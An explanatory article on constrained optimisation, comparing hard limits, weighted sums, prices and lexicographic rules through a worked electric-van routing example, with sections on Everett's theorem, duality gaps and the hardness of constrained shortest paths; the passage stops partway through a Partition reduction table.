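# Constrained optimisation as an alternative to a single value function: maximising one objective subject to limits on others

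## What does it mean to maximise one thing within limits on others?

Constrained optimisation means finding the best option by one measure among those that meet stated conditions on other measures. It is a core topic of operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and allocation, and economists use it to describe a household with a fixed income or a department with a fixed budget. It is also one of the main ways of choosing when several things matter. Emmerich and Deutz (2014), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, give the example of travelling from one country to another, where the trip should be fast, cheap and convenient but usually can't be all three. One approach is to combine the criteria into a single score, called a value function, and take the option that scores highest. The other is to optimise one criterion and limit the rest,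 as in "the fastest trip under 200 euros".

The running example is an electric van with 45 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of charge, nowhere to recharge on the way, and four possible routes to its destination.

| Route | Time (minutes) | Charge needed (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 76 | 42 |
| C | 80 | 30 |
| D | 90 | 40 |

The driver wants to arrive as early as possible, so travel time is the *objective*, the one criterion to maximise or minimise. (Minimising time is the same problem as maximising its negative.) The van's 45 kWh is a *limit*, or constraint, which is a bound on another criterion, here energy use. An option that satisfies every limit is *feasible*. Route A is the fastest of the four but needs 5 kWh more than the van has, so it is infeasible. The answer is B, the fastest of the remaining routes.

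Route D is a worse choice than C whatever the driver's priorities, because C is ten minutes quicker and uses 10 kWh less. One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An option that nothing dominates is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal. A, B and C are all efficient because, among these three, a quicker route always uses more charge. Efficiency does not determine feasibility, since A is efficient but infeasible and D is feasible but dominated.

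Removing dominated options cuts the list from four routes to three, but doesn't determine which of the three to choose. In *Multi-objective optimization*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL, Bierlaire stresses that optimisation can find the efficient options and show the trade-offs between them, but choosing one requires preferences, policy goals or some other criterion from outside the mathematics. Setting a limit is one way to supply that criterion.

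Route B leaves 3 kWh in the battery, so the charge limit is *slack*, meaning that some of the allowance goes unused. Even so, the limit is the only thing keeping the van off route A. A limit is *binding* if relaxing it slightly would improve the result. This one isn't, because the van has to choose between whole routes. With 4 extra kWh it would still take B, but 5 extra kWh would put it on A and save 16 minutes.

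Binding limits are easier to see when the choice is continuous. Suppose a driver can travel a 100-kilometre road at any speed v, in kilometres per hour, and the trip uses 20 + v²/400 kWh (a formula invented for easy arithmetic). With 45 kWh available, the fastest feasible speed is 100, and the trip takes an hour. With 46 kWh, the driver could do about 102 and arrive a little over a minute sooner. The limit therefore binds, and the value of a little more charge can be measured in minutes saved.

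In general form the problem reads:

maximise f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ b_i, for i = 1, …, m.

x is an option, f(x) is the objective, g_i(x) is the option's value on the i-th other criterion, and b_i is the upper limit on that value. For the van, x is one of the four routes, f is minus the travel time, and the only limit is on g, the charge needed, with b = 45. A lower limit fits the same form after a change of sign, since "safety of at least s" is the same as "minus safety of at most minus s". Emmerich and Deutz minimise instead of maximising, move each b_i to the left so that the limit is always zero, and list equations separately from inequalities. In their example of a chemical reactor, the critical temperature that the process must not exceed gives an inequality, and the conservation of mass gives an equation.

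### How the same choice looks with a value function or a ranking

A value function instead combines the van's two objectives into one quantity to maximise. Arthur Geoffrion's *Solving Bicriterion Mathematical Programs* (1967) gives the standard version for two objectives that share no common unit, a utility function that increases in each of them. The simplest such function is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. Because the function increases in both objectives, every kWh saved is worth something, however many are left over.

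The limit rules out any option that uses more than 45 kWh, however much time it saves. Among the remaining options, charge makes no difference, so a van that arrives with 3 kWh to spare has done no worse than one that arrives with 15. B is four minutes faster than C but uses 12 kWh more. A driver who pays for the electricity might well prefer C, but B is still the answer under this limit. A weighted sum never ranks B first on this list, whatever the weights, so the two methods can give different answers.

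People who want one consideration to come first sometimes use a third method, lexicographic choice. It ranks the criteria, takes the best options on the first, and uses the second only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the next. If saving charge comes first, the van takes route C, because 30 kWh is the lowest figure in the table. This is a much stronger commitment than a limit of 45 kWh, because the driver must use as little charge as possible, however long the trip takes, rather than just keep enough to get there.

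Bierlaire calls this a strong assumption and adds the practical worry that small errors in modelling or measurement can have large effects. For example, if a fifth route used 30.1 kWh and took 65 minutes, the rule would still send the van down C, which is fifteen minutes slower, to save 0.1 kWh, a difference the driver's instruments may not register. The usual fix is to find the best attainable level of the first criterion, then optimise the second while keeping the first within a set tolerance of that level. With a best level of 30 kWh and a tolerance of 15 kWh, the van may use up to 45 kWh, so this is the same as the original problem.

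Constrained choice is lexicographic if the first criterion is only whether an option respects the limits. An option doesn't rank higher for respecting them by a wider margin.

### Where limits come from

A limit is written as the same kind of inequality wherever it comes from. In *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, Quade (1981) names four sources of the constraints on a decision maker: nature, circumstance, authority, and the decision maker's own choice.

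The limit on the van's charge is physical. A battery that holds 45 kWh cannot deliver 50, so there is no reason to ask whether the extra 5 kWh would be worth having unless a bigger battery is available.

Suppose instead that the battery could hold 60 kWh, but the fleet manager allots each van 45 kWh a day from the depot's supply. The arithmetic is the same, so route B is still the best choice within the limit. But the manager could have given this van 50 kWh and another van 40, and the 16 minutes that route A would gain are a reason to consider doing so. A budget is this kind of limit, because somebody divided up a larger total and could have divided it differently.

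A limit can also express a judgement about what is good enough. Suppose the company requires every van to arrive with at least 5 kWh in reserve. The usable charge falls to 40 kWh, which rules out B, so the answer becomes C, which is four minutes slower. Physics doesn't determine the size of the reserve, and a 3 kWh minimum would have allowed B.

Quade describes how the Wilmington Bureau of Fire wanted to hold down deaths, injuries and property losses, but nobody knew how those depended on where the fire companies were stationed. The bureau and its analysts instead aimed to keep travel times and workloads at "acceptable" or "reasonable" levels. Quade takes those words to stand for the experience of fire officers, who would have to say what was acceptable. The Greater New York Blood Program, discussed in the same chapter, had clearer aims. It required blood to be available when and where patients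 needed it, except that elective uses could wait if necessary. While meeting that requirement, it wanted to throw away as little outdated blood as possible and keep costs down. Quade gives the clarity of these aims much of the credit for the study's success, though they still include two things to minimise, waste and cost.

Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues (1980), in *Guidance for Decision*, side with the policy analyst Giandomenico Majone, who held that one may always give up a little of an objective if the whole is better for it, but that a constraint has force only if one may not trade it away. They also report the different view of Herbert Simon, the theorist of organisations, who thought it clearer to see a decision as a search for actions that satisfy a whole set of constraints. He considered it largely a matter of convenience which of them is called the "goal". The van example partly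 supports Simon. Minimising charge subject to arriving within 78 minutes also yields B, with time now the limit and charge the objective. With a deadline of 80 minutes, however, the answer is C, so it does matter which criterion is fixed and at what level.

Majone distinguishes a hard limit from a *penalty*, sometimes called a soft constraint, which allows the excess but worsens the route's score. If each kWh above 45 adds 2 minutes, route A scores 60 + 10 = 70 and beats B's 76. At 4 minutes per kWh, A scores 80 and B wins. The two routes tie at 3.2 minutes per kWh. For a van that cannot recharge, the 2-minute penalty is a mistake, because it leads to choosing a route on which the battery runs flat. But if a roadside charger could supply the missing 5 kWh in ten minutes, the 2-minute penalty would be accurate, and a hard limit would needlessly hold the van to a 76-minute trip when a 70-minute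 one was available.

### Why "the most effect at the least cost" states no problem

"The most effect at the least cost" doesn't define an objective. For the van, it would mean finding the fastest route that also uses the least charge, but A is the fastest and C uses the least charge. The phrase gives no rule for choosing between them, so the problem can't be solved until someone sets a limit on either time or charge.

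Hitch and McKean (1960) made this point to defence planners in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*. Roland McKean, an economist at the RAND Corporation, had already explained the reasoning in a paper for the Joint Economic Committee's *Federal Expenditure Policy for Economic Growth and Stability* (1957). He wrote that when gains and costs share a unit, the proper test is gains minus costs. A forest service can put a dollar value on the timber it saves, subtract the cost of the fire engines, and choose the equipment with the largest difference. It does not need to fix a budget in advance. Defence and many other public services cannot use this test because their gains and costs have no common unit. For example, 10 million dollars cannot be subtracted from 20,000 patent applications.

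The next best procedure is to fix either the cost or the output at a reasonable level and optimise the other. McKean gives the example of a 50-dollar budget. If the best policy within that budget yields a gain of 100, then the cheapest way to gain 100 is the same policy, at 50 dollars. The two tests agree provided the levels match, so the analyst should fix whichever level can be set more confidently. In the van example, the fastest route within 42 kWh and the route that uses the least charge within 76 minutes are both B.

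Ranking options by their ratio of effect to cost, without fixing either one, can favour an option that is too small for the job. McKean warned against this with an example of two fire engines. One costs 10,000 dollars and pumps 10,000 units of water a minute, and the other costs 50,000 dollars and pumps 25,000. The small engine pumps twice as much water per dollar, but the ratio doesn't account for how much water a fire needs, so the small engine may also be, in his words, "an inexpensive way to let fires get out of control".

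McKean saw fixing one side as a compromise. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, gives the example of a machinery firm comparing ways to deliver spare parts. The firm wants profit, but its analysts can't trace each delivery system's effect on profit, so they look for the cheapest way to provide, say, 48-hour delivery. He thought this was often satisfactory, but that few firms would be content to learn only the cheapest way of earning a given revenue. The fixed level stands in for a valuation that nobody has managed to make, so the answer is only as good as the level. McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, argues against fixing a budget regardless of what it buys, or a need regardless of what it costs to meet. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later distinguished two kinds of efficiency. In Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, "pure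 efficiency" means meeting a given objective at the lowest cost, or getting the most from given resources, while "mixed efficiency" means that the analyst starts to alter the objective to suit the resources.

Operations researchers call this procedure the ε-constraint method, after the Greek letter usually used for the bounds. They trace it to a two-page 1971 article by Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer, which later work such as *Improved ε-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Programming* cites. McKean's papers show that the practice is older than the name. Analysts often run the method repeatedly with different bounds to see which options it selects. For the van, it selects C at charge limits from 30 to just under 42 kWh, B from 42 to just under 50, and A from 50 upwards, but never D.

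Bierlaire points out that an optimum found this way may be only *weakly* efficient, meaning that no option beats it on every criterion, though another may equal it on some and beat it on the rest. For example, a further route might take 76 minutes, like B, but use 44 kWh. B dominates it, yet both are fastest within the 45 kWh limit, and the problem as written gives no reason to prefer B. A second pass fixes this by choosing the route that uses the least charge among those that tie for fastest.

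## How does a limit differ from a weight or a price?

A limit caps how much of something a decision maker may use. A price, or a weight in a weighted sum, penalises every unit used but leaves the amount open. In some problems, the difference doesn't affect the outcome, because for every limit there is a price that leads to the same choice. This isn't true of the van's routes, so this section begins with a problem where it is.

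### Where a limit and a price agree

Suppose a workshop has 10 hours of machine time to split between chairs and tables. Spending x hours on chairs earns √x, in hundreds of euros, and spending y hours on tables earns 2√y. The workshop wants to

maximise √x + 2√y subject to x + y ≤ 10.

Because of the square roots, each further hour on a product earns less than the hour before. At the best split, a little extra time must earn the same on chairs as on tables, since otherwise the workshop could earn more by moving time from one to the other. Extra time earns 1/(2√x) per hour on chairs and 1/√y on tables. These are equal when y = 4x, so the best split is x = 2 and y = 8, which earns √2 + 2√8, or about 7.07.

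At that split both rates are 0.354. This is the *multiplier* of the time limit, also called its shadow price. It measures the gain per unit from a small extra amount of the limited resource. If the workshop gets an eleventh hour, the best split becomes 2.2 and 8.8 hours, and earnings rise to 7.416, a gain of 0.345. That is slightly less than 0.354 because each extra hour of machine time adds less than the one before. With only six extra minutes, the gain is 0.353 per hour.

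Now remove the limit and charge 0.354 for every hour instead:

maximise √x + 2√y − 0.354(x + y).

The workshop gains by making chairs until the rate falls to 0.354, at 2 hours, and tables until it falls to the same rate, at 8 hours. It therefore uses exactly 10 hours, although nothing stops it from using more. The price also splits the problem in two, because whoever runs the chair line can choose its hours without knowing anything about tables. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* sets up a similar problem for a network in which x_i units of capacity are worth w_i log x_i to user i. At a price of λ, each user takes w_i/λ. The price at which users take exactly the capacity b is therefore the sum of the w_i, divided by b, and each user's share is proportional to w_i.

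A price and a limit that lead to the same choice now can lead to different choices when values change, because the limit fixes the number of hours used while the price fixes the value of the last hour. If tables double in value, so that y hours earn 4√y, a workshop with a 10-hour limit still uses 10 hours, and the multiplier rises from 0.354 to 0.652. A workshop that has no limit and still pays 0.354 an hour would now use 34 hours.

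Setting a limit also requires knowing what amount is acceptable or available, whereas setting a weight requires knowing what a unit is worth. Bierlaire gives the example of weighing the aims of a train service that should be quick, use few trains and carry many passengers. The analyst converts each aim into money, using an estimate of what travellers' time is worth, the cost of running a train and the revenue from passengers.

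### Everett's theorem

Part of this agreement survives even without diminishing returns or divisible resources. Hugh Everett, a physicist who had moved into defence research, pointed this out in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). Let X be any set of options, let f and g be any functions that assign a number to each option, and let λ be any price that isn't negative. The theorem is:

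If x* maximises f(x) − λg(x) over X, then x* also maximises f(x) among the options in X for which g(x) is no more than g(x*).

The proof takes a few lines. Because x* has the highest score after paying the price,

f(x*) − λg(x*) ≥ f(x) − λg(x) for every option x,

and moving one term across gives

f(x*) ≥ f(x) + λ[g(x*) − g(x)].

If x uses no more than x* does, the bracket and λ are both zero or positive, so f(x*) ≥ f(x). With several limits, each has its own price, and the same argument works with a sum of such terms.

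The proof assumes nothing about X, so it covers a choice between whole routes. For the van, f is minus the travel time, g is the charge, and λ is a weight w in minutes per kWh, so the driver minimises time + w × charge. At half a minute per kWh, route A scores 85, C scores 95 and B scores 97. A has the lowest score, so by the theorem it is the fastest route using at most 50 kWh. At 2 minutes per kWh, C has the lowest score, so it is the fastest route using at most 30 kWh. Neither result identifies the fastest route for a driver with 45 kWh. The theorem gives a limit only after a weight has been chosen and a route found, but the driver has to start with the limit.

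In practice, finding prices that satisfy the limits means guessing. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, describe a routine of picking prices, solving the priced problem, comparing the amounts used with the amounts available, and adjusting the prices until the amounts are close enough. This is easy with one limit, because a higher price never leads to more use. They remark that Everett had left the choice of prices largely unresolved for two or more limits.

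Everett asked for prices at which the solution uses exactly the available amount of every resource, which is too strict when a limit has no effect. If the van had 60 kWh, for instance, it would take A and leave 10 kWh unused. Brooks and Geoffrion also showed that a resource can be left partly unused provided its price is zero. In the van's actual problem, this condition already rules out finding B with a price. B leaves 3 of the 45 kWh unused, so the price of charge would have to be zero, and at that price the van takes A.

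### The argument over "fail-safe"

Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution. He did not promise that it would always find one, but he reported that it succeeded in "a surprising fraction of cases". Charnes and Cooper (1965), in *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, objected that it isn't fail-safe even in simple situations where only the objective has an awkward shape. They found that each priced problem is then easy to solve, but that there seems to be no way to combine the solutions into a reasonable answer to the original problem. Everett (1965) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Comments on Preceding Note*.

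For example, a firm can put any amount x from 0 to 10 into a project that earns x², so returns increase with scale, but its budget is only 5. The best it can do is spend all 5 and earn 25. The multiplier exists and is correct. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, an economics tutorial, works through the case where x must equal c. The best value is c², and the multiplier is 2c, the rate at which c² rises with c. At c = 5 the multiplier is 10, and a budget of 5.1 would indeed earn about 1 more.

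Suppose instead that the firm has no budget limit and pays 10 per unit. Its profit, x² − 10x, is zero at x = 0 and x = 10. At x = 5, the best choice under the limit, profit is −25, the lowest it can be. At any lower price the firm spends 10, and at any higher price it spends nothing. Averaging these two answers doesn't help either. The average spend is 5, but the average revenue is 50, twice what a spend of 5 earns.

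So a multiplier can correctly measure what a little more of a resource is worth and still fail as a price. Charnes and Cooper's objection does not refute the theorem, since any answer the method gives is correct. But the term "fail-safe" overstates the method's reliability, because it can also give no answer, which is a failure for someone with a fixed budget.

### Why no weight selects route B

In the van example, B beats A when 76 + 42w < 60 + 50w, which requires w > 2. B beats C when 76 + 42w < 80 + 30w, which requires w < 1/3. No value of w meets both conditions, so B is never the best option.

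| Minutes per kWh (w) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 84.4 | 86 |
| 1 | 110 | 118 | 110 |
| 3 | 210 | 202 | 170 |

When charge has a low weight, B beats C but loses to A, and when charge has a high weight, B beats A but loses to C. At w = 1, A and C tie, and B is 8 minutes behind both. An efficient option that no weighted sum selects is called *unsupported*. *ParetoChat* (2026) defines the term this way and traces the weighted-sum method to a paper Zadeh published in 1963, the same year as Everett's.

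A graph with time on one axis and charge on the other shows why. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, represents a weighted sum as a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum means moving the line down and to the left as far as it can go while still touching an option. For the van, the line ends up touching A or C, or both when w = 1. B is behind the straight line from A to C. It uses 42 kWh and takes 76 minutes, while a trip on that line using the same charge would take 68. If a new bypass cut B to 67 minutes, B would be in front of that line and win at w = 1.

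A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the *convex hull* of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. To compare options, we enlarge the hull by adding every point that is worse than one already in it. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) places the unsupported points in the interior of this enlarged hull, where no pushed line can reach them. Supported points are on its edge.

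A point can be on the edge without being a corner. A route that took 68 minutes and 42 kWh would be exactly on the line from A to C, so it would tie with them at w = 1 and never win outright. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, calls such an option supported but not "extreme-supported", and warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions. He also proves that lexicographic choice always ends at an extreme-supported option, so a driver who ranks the criteria cannot arrive at B either. Putting time first leads to A if the limit is ignored, and putting charge first leads to C.

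Convexity is also why weights worked in the workshop example. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, give the general result for minimising several criteria: if the attainable combinations, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, then each efficient option has some weights that select it. This condition holds if the set of options is convex and every criterion is a convex function, which in the workshop's case amounts to diminishing returns.

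### How common are unsupported options?

Ordinary numbers can produce an efficient option that no set of weights selects. Cordone, in *Decision Methods and Models*, a course at the University of Milan, gives an example with three sites and three possible links, any two of which connect all the sites. Each link has two kinds of cost, which are 1 and 13 for the first link, 3 and 10 for the second, and 6 and 8 for the third. The three possible networks therefore cost 4 and 23, 7 and 21, or 9 and 18, and all three are efficient. With equal weights the totals are 27, 28 and 27, and with any other weights the middle network's total exceeds the lowest by even more. Cordone notes that the middle network may still be a good compromise, and a limit of 7 or 8 on the first cost selects it. He adds that supported options, those that some set of weights selects, make up a shrinking share of the efficient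 ones as the number of criteria grows.

The same thing happens in engineering design with continuous variables. De Weer and colleagues studied topology optimisation, which uses a computer to determine where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. Earlier studies had often reported smooth, convex trade-off curves between criteria such as weight and stiffness. De Weer and colleagues found that the curve in their experiments was made of pieces from different families of designs, and that it could have non-convex parts or gaps. A weighted sum misses the non-convex parts.

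A scoring rule can still select B if it doesn't use a fixed weight. The earlier penalty of 4 minutes for each kWh above 45 is one such rule. More generally, Cordone points out that value functions with curved lines of equal value can reach unsupported options. To select B this way, however, someone has to know the level above which each extra kWh should count more heavily, which is much the same knowledge that setting a limit requires.

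### The duality gap

Even when no price selects the right route, prices reveal something about it. For any w that isn't negative, give each route the score

time + w × (charge − 45).

A feasible route uses at most 45 kWh, so the second term is zero or negative and its score is no higher than its travel time. At every price, the lowest score among all routes, feasible or not, is therefore a lower bound on the travel time of the fastest feasible route.

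At w = 0 the bound is 60 minutes, A's travel time, and at w = 0.5 it is 62.5. At w = 1 A and C both score 65 and B scores 73, so the bound is 65. Any higher price lowers C's score and therefore the bound, so 65 minutes is the best bound that pricing can give. The true optimum is 76 minutes, and the 11-minute difference is the *duality gap*. The bound is still useful because it proves, without any search, that no route within 45 kWh takes less than 65 minutes. Route-planning algorithms use such bounds to discard partial routes early.

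The 65 minutes is the travel time of a blend of three quarters of A and one quarter of C, not of an actual trip. The blend uses 45 kWh and lies on the straight line from A to C. More generally, for whole-number problems with linear costs and limits, *About Lagrangian Methods in Integer Optimization* (Frangioni, 2004) states that the best bound from pricing equals the bound from a relaxed problem over a convex hull. In effect, pricing solves the problem as if blends of options were available. Brooks and Geoffrion suggest treating the blend as a random choice that picks A three times in four, but a single trip can't be three quarters of A.

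At each step, their method for finding prices computes the best blend of the options found so far that respects the limits on average, then uses the multipliers from that small problem as the next prices. Starting from A and C, the best blend is three quarters A and one quarter C, at a price of 1 minute per kWh. Solving the priced problem at that price yields nothing better than A and C, so the procedure stops without ever finding B.

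The gap depends on the limit:

| Charge limit (kWh) | Fastest feasible route | True optimum (minutes) | Best priced bound (minutes) | Gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | C | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | C | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 42 | B | 76 | 68 | 8 |
| 45 | B | 76 | 65 | 11 |
| 49 | B | 76 | 61 | 15 |
| 50 | A | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Between 30 and 50 kWh the bound falls by one minute per kWh, so the best price is 1 throughout. But the actual saving is zero from 45 to 46 kWh and 16 minutes from 49 to 50. So where there is a gap, the best price is not the value of one more unit. A fleet manager who read it that way would pay for a 46th kWh that saves no time, and would badly undervalue the 50th.

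### Many choices under one limit

Gaps matter less when many separate choices share a few limits. Suppose the vans have larger batteries, but their depot has only 45 kWh per van, which it can divide among them as it likes to minimise total travel time. With two vans, it sends one along A and one along C, and they average 70 minutes. With three, two take A and one takes C, and the average is just under 67. With four, three take A and one takes C, which uses exactly 180 kWh, averages 65 minutes and closes the gap. A gap returns for other fleet sizes, but its total never exceeds 11 minutes, which for 101 vans is about 7 seconds each.

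Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont (2024) explain the general pattern in *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman*, using the Shapley–Folkman theorem. The theorem implies that when many sets of options are added together, the result gets ever closer to a convex set, however irregular the individual sets are. The total gap therefore has an upper bound that depends on the number of shared limits and on how irregular the individual choices are, but not on the number of choices. In their example, each plant in a power network is either off or running between a minimum and a maximum output, and the plants together must meet demand in every period. There are usually far more plants than periods, so the gap is small relative to the total cost.

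*Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) stresses that the theorem bounds the gap without showing how to construct a solution that achieves it. Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont give a construction that approximates the best priced bound with a blend of many candidate solutions, then trims the blend until almost every plant has a single plan. With m shared limits, at most m + 1 plants are left with a plan they can't carry out, and those plans need repair.

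Pricing therefore works reasonably well for running a large fleet but poorly for routing a single van. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a letter about problems made up entirely of yes-or-no decisions, similarly concludes that multipliers can produce a given optimal solution if and only if it is a corner of the relevant convex set.

### Moving the limit to find every efficient option

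Running the ε-constraint method with different limits can find every efficient option, supported or not, as two short proofs show.

Every efficient option solves the problem for some choice of limits. If we set each limit at an efficient option's own level, which for B is 42 kWh, that option is feasible. Any feasible option that did better on the objective would also be at least as good on every limited criterion, so it would dominate the efficient option, which is impossible because efficient options are not dominated. The argument doesn't assume convexity.

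In the other direction, if a problem with limits has only one optimal solution, that solution is efficient. Any option that dominated it would be no worse on the limited criteria, so it would respect the limits. It would also be no worse on the objective, so the problem would have two optimal solutions, not one.

The word "only" matters because ties can let dominated options through. In the earlier example, a route tied with B at 76 minutes but used 44 kWh to B's 42. Adding a small bonus for saving charge to the objective breaks the tie without solving a second time. If each kWh counts as 0.01 minutes, B scores 76.42 and the other route 76.44.

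The bonus has to be small. At half a minute per kWh, B scores 97 and C scores 95, so the solver returns C and misses B again. Any bonus below a third of a minute is safe for these routes, but in a large problem the safe size may be hard to know in advance. Running a second solve instead removes the need to choose a size, but takes longer.

A weighted sum can also find B if every criterion has a limit. In *On the representation of the search region in multi-objective optimization*, Klamroth, Lacour and Vanderpooten (2015) describe a method that minimises, for example, the sum of all the criteria, but only among options that are strictly better than a given bound on each one. Once A and C are known, the next search for the van covers only routes that take less than 80 minutes and use less than 50 kWh. B is the only such route, so the search selects it whatever the weights. Any solution found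 this way is efficient, because an option that dominated it would also be within the bounds and have a lower sum.

### Running the sweep

Listing the van's three efficient routes takes four solves. The first has no energy limit and finds route A, which uses 50 kWh. The second requires less than 50 kWh and finds B, which uses 42. The third requires less than 42 and finds C, which uses 30. The fourth requires less than 30 and finds no feasible route, so the list is complete.

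Each new limit comes from the last answer because fixed steps can miss answers or repeat them. Lowering the limit in steps of 10 kWh, from 50 to 40 to 30, would have found A once and C twice and missed B. Steps of 5 kWh would have found B, but would also have found C three times. *Multiobjective Optimization* still recommends limits over weights, partly because they reach the whole trade-off curve and partly because they are easier to choose. A limit of 45 kWh is a quantity of charge, whereas a weight of 0.7 doesn't correspond to anything the driver can observe.

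Someone still has to choose a limit within the useful range, and De Weer and colleagues found that this complicated their experiments. A bound below 30 kWh leaves the van with no route, and a bound above 50 has no effect. The team prefers a method due to Pascoletti and Serafini, which starts from a reference point and relaxes all the limits together until some option fits. For the van, the method could start from the ideal of 60 minutes and 30 kWh, which no route achieves, and allow one more minute and one more kWh at each step. After 16 steps the limits are 76 minutes and 46 kWh, and B fits. A and C would each have needed 20 steps. In the team's tests this method handled breaks and sharp bends in the curve best, while weighted sums and the ε-constraint method sometimes produced clusters of similar designs with gaps between them. However, someone must decide how fast to relax each limit relative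 to the others, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing weights.

More criteria mean more solves. With two criteria, as with the van, the ε-constraint method needs at most one more solve than there are efficient outcomes, according to Dächert and Klamroth's *A linear bound on the number of scalarizations* (2013). For three criteria, the best earlier guarantee was the square of that maximum, and they reduced it to one less than twice the number of efficient outcomes. With 100 efficient outcomes, the guarantee fell from 10,201 solves to 199. These are worst cases, and in experiments the earlier method had needed far fewer solves than its guarantee. Klamroth and colleagues later showed that, for p criteria, the number of solves grows no faster than the number of efficient outcomes raised to the power p/2, rounded down, which is the square for four or five criteria and the cube for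 six.

The number of efficient outcomes is often the larger problem. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) points out that the number of unsupported options alone may grow exponentially with problem size. When it does, an analyst cannot list every outcome and has to settle for a sample or ask the decision maker where to look. Each step also takes computing time because it solves a new problem from scratch, which *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) names as a shortcoming of methods of this kind.

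Much of the popularity of weights comes from the fact that they often work with existing single-objective algorithms. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) notes that a weighted sum leaves the set of feasible options unchanged, so in many cases the problem is still an ordinary one with a single objective. For example, a navigation program that finds the fastest route through a road network can minimise time + w × charge if each road's travel time is replaced with a number that combines time and charge used. Changing the numbers on the roads isn't enough to find "the fastest route within 45 kWh", because whether the van has enough charge left to take a road depends on how much it has already used. Cordone lists among the drawbacks of limits that the extra constraints often make the basic algorithm unusable.

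## Why can adding one limit make an easy problem hard?

The van had only four routes to compare, so it was easy to pick the fastest one within 45 kWh. In a road network, each road takes some time and uses some charge, and there can be far too many routes to list. Finding the fastest route within a budget for a second resource is called the *constrained shortest path* problem. Baum, Dibbelt and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Engineering Constrained Shortest Path Algorithms for Battery Electric Vehicles*, point out that this is exactly the problem of routing an electric vehicle that recovers no energy when braking. A computer can quickly find the fastest route in any network if there is no charge limit. Once the limit is added, no known method is both exact and fast on every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists.

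### Why one record per place is enough without a limit

Suppose two roads lead from the depot to a village, a main road (30 minutes, 25 kWh) and a lane (40 minutes, 15 kWh). A single road continues from the village to the customer (30 minutes, 25 kWh). If only time matters, we can ignore the lane, because a driver who takes the main road reaches the village ten minutes earlier and keeps that lead whatever comes next. More generally, if some part of a route isn't the fastest way between its two ends, replacing it with a faster one shortens the whole trip. So every part of a fastest route is itself a fastest route between its ends, and a computer needs to store only one number for each place, the shortest time in which the van can get there.

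Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, finds these numbers in order of time, starting with zero at the depot. At each step it takes the place with the smallest provisional time, makes that time final, and checks whether continuing from there gives a shorter time to any neighbouring place. No route found later can beat the final time, because every other unfinished route has already taken at least as long. Each place becomes final once, so the work grows only slightly faster than the size of the map.

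With a charge limit, swapping the slower way to the village for the faster one can leave the van without enough charge to finish the trip. If the van starts with 45 kWh, the main road leaves it with 20 kWh at the village, but the last road needs 25 kWh. A computer that had stored only the 30-minute route to the village would report that the van cannot reach the customer. The slower lane leaves 30 kWh, so the best route uses it and takes 70 minutes in total.

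The obvious fix is to keep both records. Dumitrescu and Boland's *Algorithms for the weight constrained shortest path problem* describes a method that gives each place a set of labels, each recording the time and charge of one partial route to that place. The method discards a label only if another label at the same place dominates it. It would discard the label for a second lane to the village at 45 minutes and 20 kWh, because the first lane is better on both counts, but it would keep the labels for the main road and the first lane. This method always leads to the right answer, but the number of labels can be very large.

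### How the records multiply

Suppose the van follows a chain of road segments, each with two versions, one that uses only time and one that uses only charge. The first segment takes either 1 minute or 1 kWh, the second either 2 minutes or 2 kWh, the third either 4 minutes or 4 kWh, and the amounts keep doubling. After three segments there are eight partial routes, with times from 0 to 7 minutes and energy use from 7 down to 0 kWh. Saving a minute always uses one more kWh, so none of the eight dominates another. After n segments there are 2ⁿ partial routes, all of them efficient, which means about a million after 20 segments and more than a million billion after 50.

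Baum and colleagues discuss a realistic version of this, in which a driver can save charge by going more slowly. The simplest way to model the choice of speed is to draw each road several times, once for each speed. The number of efficient combinations of speeds can then grow exponentially, even along a single route.

The chain shows that keeping labels can be slow, but not that the problem is hard, because a proof of hardness has to cover every possible method, including undiscovered ones. This chain is easy to solve without labels. With six segments, the numbers double from 1 to 32 and add up to 63. A route that uses exactly 45 kWh draws charge on the segments numbered 32, 8, 4 and 1 and takes time on the other two, for a total of 18 minutes. The binary form of 45 gives this route directly.

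### The reduction from Partition

Computer scientists prove that a problem is hard by translating another problem into it, which they call a *reduction*. If a fast method for finding the best route under a limit would also quickly solve a problem for which no one has found a fast method, then a fast method for routes is unlikely to exist. The usual choice for the other problem is Partition, which is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

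The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 add up to 30, so two groups with equal sums would each have to total 15. We can represent this as a chain with one segment for each number, where the van uses either that many minutes or that many kWh.

| Segment | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes, 0 kWh | 0 minutes, 4 kWh |
| 2 | 5 minutes, 0 kWh | 0 minutes, 5 kWh |
| 3 | 6 minutes, 0 kWh | 0 minutes, 6 kWh |
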